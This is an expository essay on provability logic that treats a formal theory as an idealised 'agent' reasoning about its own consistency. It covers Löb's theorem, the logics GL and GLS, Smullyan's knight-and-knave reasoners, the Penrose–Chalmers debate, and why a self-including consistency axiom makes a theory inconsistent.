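# Formal agents that bet on their own consistency: Löb's theorem, new axioms, proof length and self-modification

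## The formal agent and what it can say about itself

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, and its theorems are the sentences that follow from the axioms by the rules. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the natural numbers under addition and multiplication and allow proof by induction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a theory like PA can express statements about its own proofs, including the statement that it never proves a contradiction. He also showed, in his second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of sufficient strength proves this statement about itself.

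Some logicians state the result in terms of an agent that believes exactly what some theory proves. If the theory is consistent, the agent will never come to believe that it is, although anyone who relies on the theory takes its consistency for granted. The agent can still try to adopt the belief by adding it as a new axiom, changing the notion of proof, or giving it a probability short of certainty. These methods have different drawbacks, and one way of adding the axiom leads to a contradiction.

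### The agent as a theory

Let T be a computably listed set of axioms that includes those of PA, meaning that a program can print all the axioms of T. A program can then print all the theorems too. The agent believes exactly the theorems of T. Bruno Marchal identifies a theory with its theorem-printing program in the mailing-list message *Re: Lobian Machine* (2005), and in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (2004) he adopts the matching rule that a machine believes a sentence if and only if it asserts it.

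This is a severe idealisation. It ignores time, since a theorem counts as a belief whether its shortest proof has ten lines or more lines than there are atoms in the galaxy. The logician Raymond Smullyan, whose puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987) treats the subject through imaginary reasoners, concedes that his assumptions imply "something like immortality". It also ignores errors in reasoning. Every proof is correct, so a false belief can only come from a false axiom. Finally, the agent never revises its beliefs. It never withdraws a theorem, and if it gains an axiom that T did not already prove, the result is a different theory and so a different agent. This will matter because a sentence about what T proves need not hold of the theory that results from adding to T.

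### Proofs as numbers

Sentences of arithmetic are about numbers, so statements about proofs have to be encoded as statements about numbers. Each symbol gets a number, and these numbers are combined into a single code number for each sentence and each finite list of sentences. A mechanical procedure can check whether a list is a correct proof, so "n is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code m" is a computable relation between n and m. PA is strong enough to represent every computable relation, so there is a formula Prf(x, y) such that T proves Prf(n, m) whenever the relation holds between n and m, and proves ¬Prf(n, m) whenever it does not. The formula Prov(y), "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)", then expresses provability in T.

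The symbol □p abbreviates Prov applied to the code of p. It means "p is provable in T", and it is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic. The notation misleads slightly, as the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* point out, because □p contains only the numeral for p's code and not p itself. With ⊥ for a fixed contradiction, such as "0 is not equal to 0", and ⊤ for a fixed tautology, the rest of the vocabulary follows:

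- ◇p is ¬□¬p: T does not refute p, so p is consistent with T.
- Con(T) is ¬□⊥, or equivalently ◇⊤: T proves no contradiction.

If □p is true, a finite calculation can confirm it by checking a proof of p. Con(T), however, says that no number is the code of a proof of ⊥. Checking any one number is a routine calculation in T, but no finite number of these checks establishes the claim for all numbers.

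Coding also makes self-reference possible. The *diagonal lemma* states that for every formula C(x) with one free variable there is a sentence k such that T proves k ↔ C(code of k). Marchal illustrates this with the property of being odd, which involves no paradox. Let d(n) be the code of the sentence obtained by substituting the numeral n for the variable in the formula with code n. The function d is computable, so T can calculate its values. Now let F(x) be the formula "d(x) is odd", let m be the code of F, and let k be the sentence F(m). By the definition of d, d(m) is the code of k, so T proves that k is equivalent to "the code of k is odd". T also settles whether k is true by computing d(m) and checking whether it is odd. Replacing "is odd" with "is not provable in T" gives Gödel's sentence G, for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G, but no such calculation settles whether G is true.

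### Three conditions on provability

Almost everything that follows about □ rests on three facts, the *derivability conditions*. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a first version in 1939 and Martin Löb simplified it in 1955. Writing T ⊢ p for "T proves p":

1. If T ⊢ p, then T ⊢ □p. When the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it.
2. T ⊢ □(p → q) → (□p → □q). The agent believes that its beliefs respect modus ponens, the rule that leads from p and p → q to q.
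3. T ⊢ □p → □□p. The agent believes, of each p, that condition 1 holds for it.

Condition 1 holds because a proof of p has a code number n, and T can prove by calculation that n codes a proof of p. Condition 2 holds because appending a proof of p to a proof of p → q, then adding q as a last line, gives a proof of q. PA can define this operation on code numbers and prove that it works. Proving condition 3 requires carrying out the argument for condition 1 inside T, which takes about a dozen pages in full.

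Condition 1 applies only to theorems of T, so it does not justify the implication p → □p. That implication is false when p is an arithmetical truth that T does not prove. Predicates other than provability can also satisfy the conditions. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* notes that the formula "x is the code of a sentence" satisfies all three, since it holds for every sentence. The conditions specify how a provability predicate must behave for the classical arguments to work, but whether the predicate expresses proof in T depends on how it was constructed.

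### Consistent, Σ1-sound, sound

T is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction. It is *sound* if every sentence of arithmetic that it proves is true. It is *Σ1-sound* if it proves no false sentence of the form "this computation halts". (Σ1 sentences claim that some number has a mechanically checkable property, and halting claims are the typical case.) Soundness implies Σ1-soundness, which implies consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including false halting claims.

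Neither implication reverses. If T is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it does not prove Con(T), so adding the axiom ¬Con(T) gives a theory that is still consistent. This new theory proves that a search through T's proofs will eventually find a contradiction, but the search actually runs forever. An agent using the theory would never contradict itself, yet it would be wrong about whether that search halts. A theory can also prove only true halting claims and still prove false sentences with more layers of "for all" and "there is".

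Consistency does guarantee that one kind of theorem is true. If a consistent T proves that a certain search never succeeds, then it never succeeds. If the search did succeed, a finite calculation would show it, and T could prove the result of that calculation. T would then be inconsistent, because it would prove both that the search succeeds and that it never does.

The agent can express its own consistency in a single sentence, but not its soundness, because no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth (a theorem of Alfred Tarski's). The nearest substitute is the *reflection schema*, the infinite collection of sentences

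□p → p, one for each sentence p of arithmetic.

If T is sound, every instance of □p → p is true. The instance with ⊥ for p, □⊥ → ⊥, is equivalent to Con(T), and the instances in which p is a halting claim together amount to Σ1-soundness. By Löb's theorem, the agent believes □p → p only when it already believes p, even though one would expect a competent agent to believe the whole schema about itself.

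### GL and its graphs

Once □ is in place one can forget the numbers and study its behaviour as a piece of modal logic, the logic of operators such as "necessarily". The logic for provability bears the name GL, after Gödel and Löb; Marchal writes G. Its axioms are all propositional tautologies together with every formula of the forms

□(A → B) → (□A → □B)

□(□A → A) → □A

and its rules are modus ponens and *necessitation*, which leads from a theorem A to the theorem □A. The second axiom is Löb's theorem, stated inside the theory. The third derivability condition needs no axiom of its own. By propositional logic and the first axiom, □A implies □(□(A ∧ □A) → (A ∧ □A)). Löb's axiom turns that into □(A ∧ □A), from which □□A follows.

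GL can also be interpreted on a finite graph, whose points are called worlds and are connected by arrows. The arrows are transitive (if u points to v and v to w, then u points to w) and never form a loop. An interpretation specifies which propositional letters are true at each world. □A is true at a world if A is true at every world it points to, and ◇A is true if A is true at one or more of those worlds. At a world with no outgoing arrows, □A is true for every A, including □⊥, because it points to no world where A could be false.

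The *rank* of a world measures its distance from such dead ends. Dead ends have rank 0, and any other world has rank one higher than the highest among the worlds it points to. So □⊥ is true at exactly the worlds of rank 0, and ◇⊤ at exactly those of rank 1 or more. ◇◇⊤ requires rank 2 or more, and so on.

Rank also explains why Löb's axiom holds on these graphs. Suppose □(□A → A) is true at w, but A fails at some world w points to. Let v be a world of lowest rank among those w points to where A fails. w also points to every world v points to, and these have lower rank than v, so A is true at all of them. Hence □A is true at v. But □A → A is also true at v, so A is true at v, which is a contradiction. Krister Segerberg showed in 1971 that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every such graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that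 he was unaware GL had anything to do with arithmetic. Any formula GL doesn't prove fails on some graph of bounded size, so a program can decide whether a given formula belongs to GL.

### Solovay's two theorems

The derivability conditions and Löb's theorem ensure that every theorem of GL correctly describes what T proves about its own provability. Solovay (1976), in *Provability interpretations of modal logic*, showed that there are no further principles of this kind. Suppose each propositional letter in a modal formula A is replaced by an arithmetical sentence, and □ is read as provability in PA. Then GL proves A if and only if PA proves the resulting sentence for every choice of replacements. Pakhomov and Soldà (2026), in *Infinitary provability logic*, summarize the result by saying that the propositional consequences of Löb's theorem exhaust what PA can prove about provability in itself.

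Solovay's proof translates finite graphs into sentences of arithmetic. If GL does not prove A, some finite graph has a world at which A is false. Solovay described a program that follows the arrows of the graph and moves to a world v only when it finds a proof in PA that it will not come to rest at v. Sentences of the form "the program comes to rest at v" then behave, as far as PA can prove, like the worlds of the graph. The program's description refers to proofs about the program itself, so Solovay's proof depends on the diagonal lemma, although *Solovay's completeness without fixed points* (2017) proves the theorem in another way.

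In a model where one world points to two dead ends, with p true at one and false at the other, neither □p nor □¬p is true at the first world, so GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p. By Solovay's theorem, there is then some arithmetical sentence that, put in place of p, makes the disjunction unprovable in PA, and PA can neither prove nor refute that sentence. The theorem guarantees only that such a sentence exists. Arbital's *Provability logic* cautions that when GL does not prove a formula, a particular replacement may still be provable.

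According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dick de Jongh and colleagues showed in 1991 that the result extends beyond PA to every Σ1-sound theory that contains a rather weak fragment of arithmetic. The result can fail without Σ1-soundness. For example, the theory T + ¬Con(T) proves that it is inconsistent, so it proves its own version of □⊥, which GL does not prove.

Solovay's other theorem concerns truth. Let GLS, which Marchal writes as G*, be the logic whose axioms are all theorems of GL plus every formula □A → A, and whose only rule is modus ponens. A formula belongs to GLS if and only if every arithmetical reading of it, with □ as provability in PA, is true. Marchal explains why GLS cannot include necessitation. The rule would turn the axiom □⊥ → ⊥ into □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's axiom would then give □⊥, and ⊥ would follow from □⊥ → ⊥. The 2017 paper *Provability Interpretation of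 Propositional and Modal Logics* restates both of Solovay's results in a more general framework.

GL describes what a sound agent can prove about its own provability, and GLS describes what is true of it. The agent's consistency, ◇⊤, is a theorem of GLS but not of GL. GLS proves it immediately, since ◇⊤ is another form of □⊥ → ⊥. GL does not prove it, because it fails on a graph with a single isolated world. Other statements that GLS proves and GL does not include ◇◇⊤, ◇◇◇⊤ and so on, as well as ◇□⊥, the true statement that the agent's inconsistency is compatible with everything it believes.

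A program can decide membership in GLS too. It lists the subformulas of A that have the form □B, then checks whether GL proves A from the reflection sentences □B → B for those subformulas. The agent can run this procedure and prove that ◇⊤ is a theorem of GLS, but if it is consistent, it cannot infer Con(T) from that.

These logics are coarse. They have no quantifiers over numbers, and Valery Vardanyan proved in 1986 that the corresponding logic with quantifiers has no computable list of axioms. The box also doesn't represent the length of proofs.

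### Smullyan's reasoners and Marchal's machines

*Forever Undecided* builds up the same structure from psychology. Smullyan writes Bp for "the reasoner believes p" and grades reasoners by how much they grasp of their own reasoning:

| Type | What the type adds | Counterpart for T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Believes all tautologies; whenever he believes p and p → q, believes q | T contains propositional logic |
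| 2 | Believes (Bp ∧ B(p → q)) → Bq | Condition 2 |
| 3 | Whenever he believes p, believes Bp | Condition 1 |
| 4 | Believes Bp → BBp | Condition 3 |

The series stops at 4 because a reasoner of type 4 already knows that he is of type 4. Each such reasoner can prove about himself whatever an outsider can prove about all of them by propositional logic. A reasoner believes in his own consistency if he believes ¬B⊥. Smullyan calls a reasoner conceited if he believes Bp → p for every p, which is the counterpart of the reflection schema.

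Even a reasoner of type 1 can be led to a false belief if he is conceited. On Smullyan's island every native is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. A native tells the reasoner, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If k stands for "the native is a knight", a reasoner who trusts the rules of the island now believes k ↔ ¬Bk, and therefore Bk → ¬k. Because he is conceited, he also believes Bk → k. From these two beliefs he concludes ¬Bk, and therefore k. He now believes k and also believes that he does not believe it, so at least one of his beliefs is false. The reasoner can avoid this by doubting the rules of the island. A theory containing arithmetic can't avoid it in the same way, because the diagonal lemma guarantees a sentence that the theory proves equivalent to its own unprovability.

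Marchal, who worked at the Université de Bruxelles, adopted Smullyan's types but called them machines. His *Löbian machine* is a machine of type 4 that also believes every instance of Löb's axiom about itself. A type 4 machine with enough arithmetic already meets this extra condition, again by the diagonal lemma. A Löbian agent is therefore one whose provability predicate provably satisfies the derivability conditions, as is the case for every T considered so far. None of this depends on Marchal's larger thesis that the laws of physics are derivable from the logic of such machines.

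### Ways of asserting one's own consistency

In *About Torkel Franzen's Book*, a message of 26 July to the Everything List, an internet discussion group, Marchal (2007) disagreed with the logician Torkel Franzén. According to Marchal, Franzén had written that a system cannot even postulate its own consistency, let alone prove it. Marchal replied that a system can postulate its own consistency, and that Franzén had confused a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability with a sentence equivalent to its own consistency.

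The two sound alike but behave differently. Marchal listed four equivalences of this sort that GL proves, and we can check them quickly with the graphs. Suppose p is equivalent to one of the formulas in the left-hand column at every world. This fixes the truth value of p at rank 0, where every □ formula is true and every ◇ formula is false. Every world of higher rank points to some world of rank 0, and we can work out the value of p at higher ranks from there.

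| p is equivalent to | Rank 0 | Rank 1 and above | So p is equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| its own unprovability, ¬□p | false | true | ◇⊤, consistency |
| its own refutability, □¬p | true | false | □⊥, inconsistency |
| its own consistency, ◇p | false | false | ⊥ |
| its own provability, □p | true | true | ⊤ |

Gödel's sentence is therefore just Con(T) in disguise, whereas a sentence equivalent to its own consistency with T is refutable.

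According to Marchal, the effect of a machine asserting its own consistency depends on which system the assertion covers. A "global" assertion covers the system that results from making it. This is the self-including axiom, and Marchal concludes that it makes the machine inconsistent; he supposes that Franzén had this case in mind. The machine can instead make a "local" assertion, adding an axiom that the system as it stood before is consistent. This predecessor axiom produces a new machine, which is sound if the old one was and has shorter proofs of many theorems. The machine can also keep its axioms unchanged and define a new provability predicate, such as □p ∧ ◇p, "p is provable and consistent". If T is consistent, this predicate holds of the same sentences as □, but T cannot prove that it does, and the new predicate obeys a different logic.

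The message is an informal post and contains no proofs of these verdicts. It is useful because it separates the possible meanings of "the agent asserts that it is consistent", and the verdict depends on which one is meant.

Marchal's list covers only outright assertion. An agent might instead assign Con(T) a high probability and act on that, as people do with most of their beliefs. Marchal's use of "bet" can mislead here, because the 2004 paper defines "to bet on p" as □p ∧ ◇p, the changed provability predicate, which involves no probability. Assigning probabilities requires a rule for giving degrees of belief to sentences that T neither proves nor refutes, and GL does not supply one.

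## Why a consistent agent cannot prove its own consistency

A conceited reasoner, who believes that he is never wrong, acquires a false belief when a native of Smullyan's island makes the right remark to him. A reasoner who believes only that he is consistent claims far less, but *Forever Undecided* shows that if he knows enough about his own reasoning, the same remark has a worse effect and makes him inconsistent.

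### The type 4 reasoner on the island

A reasoner of type 4 comes to the island and believes its rules. He also believes that he is consistent and will remain so. A native tells him, "You will never believe that I am a knight," so he now believes k ↔ ¬Bk, with k again for "the native is a knight". He reasons as follows:

1. If he ever believes k, he will believe what the native said, which is ¬Bk.
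2. If he ever believes k, he will also believe that he believes it, which is Bk.
3. So if he ever believes k, he will believe both Bk and ¬Bk, and he will be inconsistent.
4. He is consistent, so he will never believe k.
5. That is what the native said. The native told the truth and is therefore a knight.

At step 5 he believes k. A type 4 reasoner who believes something also believes that he believes it, so he now believes Bk. But he already concluded ¬Bk at step 4, so he is inconsistent.

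Steps 1 to 3 establish Bk → B⊥, which is true of any type 4 reasoner in this position, so they do not cause the inconsistency. The reasoner uses his belief in his own consistency only at step 4, where he combines it with the conditional to conclude ¬Bk. Once he is inconsistent, he believes everything, including k, so if the rules of the island hold, the native was a knave.

Smullyan also tries the remark on reasoners with less self-knowledge. He calls a reasoner peculiar if, for some p, he believes p and also believes that he does not believe p. A peculiar reasoner must have a false belief, but he can avoid contradicting himself if he doesn't notice his own beliefs. Suppose a reasoner of type 1 also believes Bp → Bq whenever he believes p → q. If he believes that he will never be peculiar, the native's remark makes him peculiar. A reasoner of type 3 who believes he will never be peculiar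 becomes inconsistent, because he notices what he believes. A reasoner must be of type 4 before belief in his own consistency is enough to cause the contradiction.

As before, the reasoner can escape by doubting the rules of the island. Smullyan adds that nothing prevents a type 4 reasoner from believing in his own consistency. The trouble comes from combining this belief with one of the form p ↔ ¬Bp. Since G ↔ ¬□G is a theorem of T, the formal agent cannot avoid such a belief without giving up much of its arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the standard proofs of the second theorem already work for primitive recursive arithmetic, which is much weaker than PA. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication escapes the problem, but it is too weak to describe proofs.

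### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent in T to its own provability, H ↔ □H. A consistent T does not prove Gödel's sentence, but it was unclear whether T proves H. Löb answered the question in 1955 with a general theorem:

If T ⊢ □p → p, then T ⊢ p.

T proves □H → H, so it proves H.

A story by Smullyan closely follows the proof. A type 4 reasoner with rheumatism trusts his doctor, who has told him that a certain cure will work if he believes it will. The reasoner has no evidence that he will ever believe this. Then a native tells him that if he ever believes the native is a knight, the cure will work. The reasoner sees that if he believed the native was a knight, he would believe the native's statement, and he would also believe that he believed the native was a knight. He would then conclude that the cure will work, and according to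 the doctor, it would. So if he believes the native is a knight, the cure will work. This is what the native said, so the reasoner concludes that the native is a knight. Because he now believes this, he also concludes that the cure will work.

In the proof, p replaces the claim that the cure will work, and the assumption □p → p replaces the doctor's advice. The diagonal lemma replaces the native with a sentence S that is equivalent in T to □S → p. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the proof in twelve lines, each of them a theorem of T:

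| Line | Theorem of T | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → p) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | S → (□S → p) | line 1 |
| 3 | □(S → (□S → p)) | line 2, condition 1 |
| 4 | □S → □(□S → p) | line 3, condition 2 |
| 5 | □S → (□□S → □p) | line 4, condition 2 |
| 6 | □S → □□S | condition 3 |
| 7 | □S → □p | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □p → p | assumption |
| 9 | □S → p | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | S | lines 1 and 9 |
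| 11 | □S | line 10, condition 1 |
| 12 | p | lines 9 and 11 |

The first seven lines hold for every p. Line 8 introduces the assumption, and from there the proof needs only propositional logic and one more use of condition 1.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where p is ⊥. Con(T) is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so if T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥. A consistent T therefore does not prove Con(T). In this case S is equivalent to ¬□S, which makes it Gödel's sentence, and the proof is essentially the island argument again. If T is also Σ1-sound, it does not prove ¬Con(T) either, because that would be a false claim that some program halts, so the agent never settles whether it is consistent.

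This is no reason to doubt that T is consistent. An inconsistent T would also prove Con(T), so a proof of Con(T) in T would not be evidence that T is consistent. Smullyan compares relying on such a proof to trusting a person because he claims always to be truthful. He also rejects the popular conclusion that nobody can know arithmetic to be consistent. The theorems of PA are all true, so PA is consistent, although PA can't formalise this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that mathematicians can prove many theories consistent by generally accepted methods. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does rule out a proof of Con(T) in any theory weaker than T. Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of strong theories, such as set theory, in a weak theory about finite strings of symbols.

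In 2010, Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz gave another proof, which does not use Gödel's sentence. It starts from Gregory Chaitin's theorem that, for some number L, a consistent PA cannot prove of any particular number that printing it requires a program longer than L. PA can prove this theorem about itself. Let N be one more than the number of programs of length L or less. There are too few of these short programs to print every number from 1 to N, so at least one of those numbers requires a longer program. If there were exactly one, the short programs would eventually print all the others. PA could prove that they did, and so prove that the remaining number requires a program longer than L, which a consistent PA cannot do. If PA could prove its own consistency, it could therefore prove that there are at least two such numbers. The same reasoning would then give at least three, and so on, until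 every number from 1 to N required a long program. But PA can also prove that a short program prints the number 1, so it would be inconsistent.

### What the agent can prove about its own limits

T can prove Löb's theorem about itself, which is why GL can take □(□p → p) → □p as an axiom. Call this sentence L. By Löb's theorem, T proves L if it proves □L → L. Reasoning in T, assume □L and □(□p → p). Condition 3 turns the second assumption into □□(□p → p). With □L, condition 2 then yields □□p. Condition 2 also turns the second assumption into □□p → □p, so □p follows.

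The agent can now prove a conditional about its own consistency. Since ¬□⊥ → (□⊥ → ⊥) is a tautology, necessitation and the first axiom of GL give

□¬□⊥ → □(□⊥ → ⊥).

By Löb's axiom, □(□⊥ → ⊥) implies □⊥, so GL proves □¬□⊥ → □⊥. The contrapositive is

Con(T) → ¬□Con(T).

So the agent believes that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, Con(T). It cannot conclude that it will never prove Con(T), because it would need Con(T) as a premise.

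More generally, a consistent agent cannot prove that it will never prove a given sentence, whatever the sentence is. If T proves ¬□p for some sentence p, it also proves □p → p, since a conditional with a false antecedent is true. By Löb's theorem T then proves p, and by condition 1 it proves □p, which contradicts ¬□p. The agent therefore cannot prove that it will never prove "1 + 1 = 3", even though it can refute that sentence with a short calculation.

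Smullyan calls a reasoner afraid to believe p if he believes that believing p would make him inconsistent. Every theory T considered here meets this definition when p is the theory's own consistency, because it proves the conditional. Smullyan shows that this fear is self-fulfilling even for a type 1 reasoner who notices his own beliefs. If such a reasoner believes B¬B⊥ → B⊥ and then comes to believe ¬B⊥, he notices the new belief and so believes B¬B⊥. He then infers B⊥, which contradicts his belief in ¬B⊥.

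### Trusting every proof

Löb's theorem applies to every instance of the reflection schema, not just to □⊥ → ⊥. An example is the instance for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The agent can believe the seemingly harmless statement "If I prove the conjecture, then it is true" only if T already proves the conjecture. In that case, the statement follows from the conjecture by propositional logic, without any assumption that the agent's proofs are reliable.

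An agent that proves □p → p for every p therefore proves every p. The twelve lines above prove each sentence directly, without first deriving a contradiction. Restricting the schema doesn't avoid the problem, because if T proves □p → p for every p in some class, it proves every sentence in that class, including any false ones. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* also derives a version of Tarski's theorem from this. A truth predicate definable in T would satisfy the three derivability conditions and the whole reflection schema, so T would be inconsistent.

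### Whether the theorem binds thinkers

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorems that no machine can match the human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In one argument, Penrose supposes that a formal system F captures a mathematician's reasoning and that the mathematician knows this. The mathematician is sure that his reasoning is sound, so he is sure that F is sound. He is also sure of the soundness of F′, which is F plus the statement that F captures his reasoning. He therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, although F′ cannot prove it. This contradicts the assumption that F′ captures everything he can now establish, so Penrose concludes that no formal system captures the mathematician's reasoning.

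Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, blames the contradiction on the mathematician's certainty that he is sound. He shows that a very similar contradiction arises without any mention of F. Let ⊢ p now mean that a thinker can assert p "unassailably" (with complete certainty), whether or not a computer could reproduce his reasoning. Chalmers assumes the three derivability conditions, with B in place of □, and ⊢ ¬B⊥, which means that the thinker can assert his own consistency. If the thinker can do Peano arithmetic, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G for which he can assert G ↔ ¬BG, and the contradiction follows as it did on the island. Chalmers thinks we should give up ⊢ ¬B⊥. He describes it as the assumption that we know we are sound, although the derivation needs only consistency, which is weaker.

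Chalmers credits the central argument to discussions with Daryl McCullough. McCullough's *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (1995) gives an informal version using the sentence "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." If Penrose's unassailable beliefs are all true, the sentence can't be one of them, so it is true. Penrose can follow this argument, so if he is certain that he is sound, he will come to believe the sentence unassailably, which makes it false. He then has a false unassailable belief, so he is not sound.

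McCullough also shows that the difficulty does not depend on computability. His example is set theory with every true sentence of arithmetic added as an axiom. No program can list these axioms, but the language of set theory can define which sentences the theory proves, and the theory still cannot prove its own consistency. McCullough concludes that if Penrose's argument worked, it would rule out every mathematical theory of the mind, computable or not.

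He adds a thought experiment to show that more intelligence would not help. Probes in a person's brain read his beliefs and light a lamp marked "yes" or "no" according to his answer to each question. The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the person believes that it won't, it flashes, and he is wrong. If his beliefs are sound, the correct answer is no, but he cannot believe it. A person who reasons from the assumption that he is sound will conclude that the answer is no and be mistaken.

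Penrose (1996) replied that self-trust is safe if it covers only a restricted class of beliefs. He imagines a believer whose only official beliefs are the true claims of the form "this computation never halts". No computer could produce exactly these beliefs. The believer may privately think that all its official beliefs are true, but that thought is not a claim of this form, so the diagonal argument does not apply.

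This does show that Chalmers's argument depends on counting the thinker's beliefs about his own beliefs as unassailable. But it does not help a computable agent, because Con(T) claims that a computation, the search for a contradiction in T, never halts. An agent that announced only theorems of this form could still express its own consistency but not prove it. Penrose would welcome the difference, since it would again make computability the source of the problem. But his mathematician must rely on his own soundness as a premise for new mathematical beliefs, and Chalmers denies that the mathematician can be certain of that premise.

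In his 2025 blog post *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the trouble lies in the concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief themselves. He begins with the Knower Paradox, which extends PA with a predicate K for "I know" and the principle that whatever is known is true, K(p) → p. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to ¬K(G). Since K(G) implies G, which implies ¬K(G), the extended theory proves ¬K(G), and therefore G. Someone who follows this proof should come to know G, yet the proof also shows that they do not know it.

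Schwarz then gives an argument about belief, which does not assume that beliefs are true:

1. Add to the language of arithmetic a predicate B that is true of exactly the sentences the thinker believes.
2. Let BC(p) be the sentence "PA proves p from finitely many sentences that the thinker believes". The extended language can express this by the usual coding.
3. Suppose the thinker has a mechanical mind, so that a program could list his beliefs, and suppose these beliefs are consistent with PA.
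4. Let B\* be the set of all sentences that PA can deduce from his beliefs. B\* is then a consistent, computably axiomatised theory containing PA, and Schwarz takes BC to satisfy the derivability conditions for it.
5. By Löb's theorem, B\* does not contain ¬BC(0 = 1). Everything the thinker believes is in B\*, so he doesn't believe ¬BC(0 = 1) either.

Schwarz concludes that such a thinker cannot consistently believe that his mathematical beliefs are consistent. He cannot even consistently believe that "1 + 1 = 3" does not follow from them. Schwarz suggests that the thinker need not be mechanical. It may be enough that whenever he believes p, he also believes that he believes p. The proof sketch uses this principle as an axiom, so the thinker would have to believe it as well as conform to it, much as a type 4 reasoner knows that he notices his own beliefs.

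One reply to these arguments is that people do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs. This reply works against Chalmers's argument. A person may believe p and p → q without believing q, so if B stands for what he actually believes, he has no reason to assert the second derivability condition. He can also believe, correctly, that he doesn't believe 0 = 1. The reply is less effective against Schwarz's argument, because BC includes the consequences of the thinker's beliefs whether or not he has drawn them. If he believed ¬BC(0 = 1), his beliefs together with PA would imply a contradiction, though he might never discover it.

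A reader of Schwarz's post raised a different objection. Suppose a person's only mathematical belief is 0 = 0, and he also believes that his mathematical beliefs are consistent. The second belief is about himself, and he need not have translated it into the sentence ¬BC(0 = 1). The reader also argued, roughly, that the person might be unable to translate it. If someone has finitely many beliefs, the obvious way to define B is to list the code numbers of those beliefs. Under ordinary codings, a sentence containing this list has a larger code number than any on the list, so it is not one of the listed beliefs. Schwarz accepted that his argument has a gap here, though he still finds it odd that B\* cannot contain ¬BC(0 = 1).

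A related reply is that a thinker may not know which theory describes him. Chalmers uses it against the simpler argument that we could recognise the soundness of any system F that captured our reasoning. F might be a simulation of an entire brain, with no recognisable axioms or rules to check, and introspection would not reveal that it described us. Brain science might, but that information would come from outside F, and F plus outside information can establish F's consistency without contradiction. This ignorance does not help a thinker who satisfies all four of Chalmers's assumptions, because none of them specifies which theory describes him.

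The formal agent can use neither reply. Its beliefs are the theorems of T, so they include everything that follows from them, and the formula that defines □ specifies the axioms of T.

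## Adding the axiom "I am consistent, with this axiom included"

A consistent agent cannot prove Con(T), but it could adopt Con(T) as an axiom. Its beliefs would then be the theorems of T + Con(T), while the new axiom states only that T is consistent. To believe that all its current beliefs are consistent, the agent needs an axiom stating that T is consistent together with that axiom itself.

### Writing the axiom

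The agent needs a sentence S that is equivalent to Con(T + S), where T + S is T with S as an extra axiom. It cannot write S by quoting S in full, because the quotation would have to contain itself. Code numbers avoid this, as they did for the sentence about its own odd code. Recall that d(n) is the code of the sentence obtained by substituting the numeral n for the variable in the formula with code n. Let F(x) be the formula "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from T together with the sentence whose code is d(x)". Let m be the code of F, and let S be the sentence F(m). Then d(m) is the code of S, and T can prove this by calculation, so

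T ⊢ S ↔ Con(T + S).

Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, traces such axioms to Stephen Kleene and Hartley Rogers. According to Willard, Rogers noted that a theorem of Kleene's lets one add to any computably listed set of axioms a sentence stating that those axioms and the sentence itself together do not prove 0 = 1.

Kleene's 1938 theorem lets a programmer write a program as if it already had access to its own code. If f is a computable procedure that takes a program's code as one of its inputs, the theorem provides a program z that gives the same result on every input x as f gives on z and x. In *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, Moschovakis (2010) remarks that the complete proof took up two lines of a short note. He uses the theorem to construct a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, that starts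 with a blank tape and prints its own description.

The same method produces the axiom by giving a program z that prints the axioms of T and then the sentence "The axioms printed by program z do not prove 0 = 1." Kleene first used the theorem to study computable notations for infinite ordinals. Rogers's 1967 textbook, which Moschovakis cites for a fuller treatment, has a chapter on self-reference.

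Logicians were slower to state the corresponding fact about sentences. Smorynski (1981), in *Fifty Years of Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, found only a particular instance of it in Gödel's 1931 paper. J. Barkley Rosser stated the diagonal lemma for sentences in 1939, and Richard Montague published a version as general as Kleene's theorem in 1962.

### How the contradiction arises

Willard calls an axiom system self-justifying if it proves its own consistency and is in fact consistent. The axiom S ensures that T + S proves its own consistency, but if T contains PA, T + S is inconsistent:

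1. T + S proves S, because S is one of its axioms.
2. T + S also proves S ↔ Con(T + S), because T does. It therefore proves Con(T + S).
3. T + S is a computably listed theory containing PA, so by the second incompleteness theorem it can prove Con(T + S) only if it is inconsistent.
4. T + S is therefore inconsistent.
5. Since T together with S leads to a contradiction, T proves ¬S.

This happens even if T is sound. PA proves only true sentences, yet PA + S is inconsistent because PA refutes S. The falsehood of S would not be enough, since ¬Con(PA) is also false and PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent.

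It is not obvious in advance that S is false. Suppose that T is sound. If S were true, all the axioms of T + S would be true, so T + S would be consistent, which is what S states. If S were false, T + S would be inconsistent, so T would refute S, and a sound theory can refute a false sentence. Neither assumption leads directly to a contradiction, whereas both do for the liar sentence, "This sentence is false."

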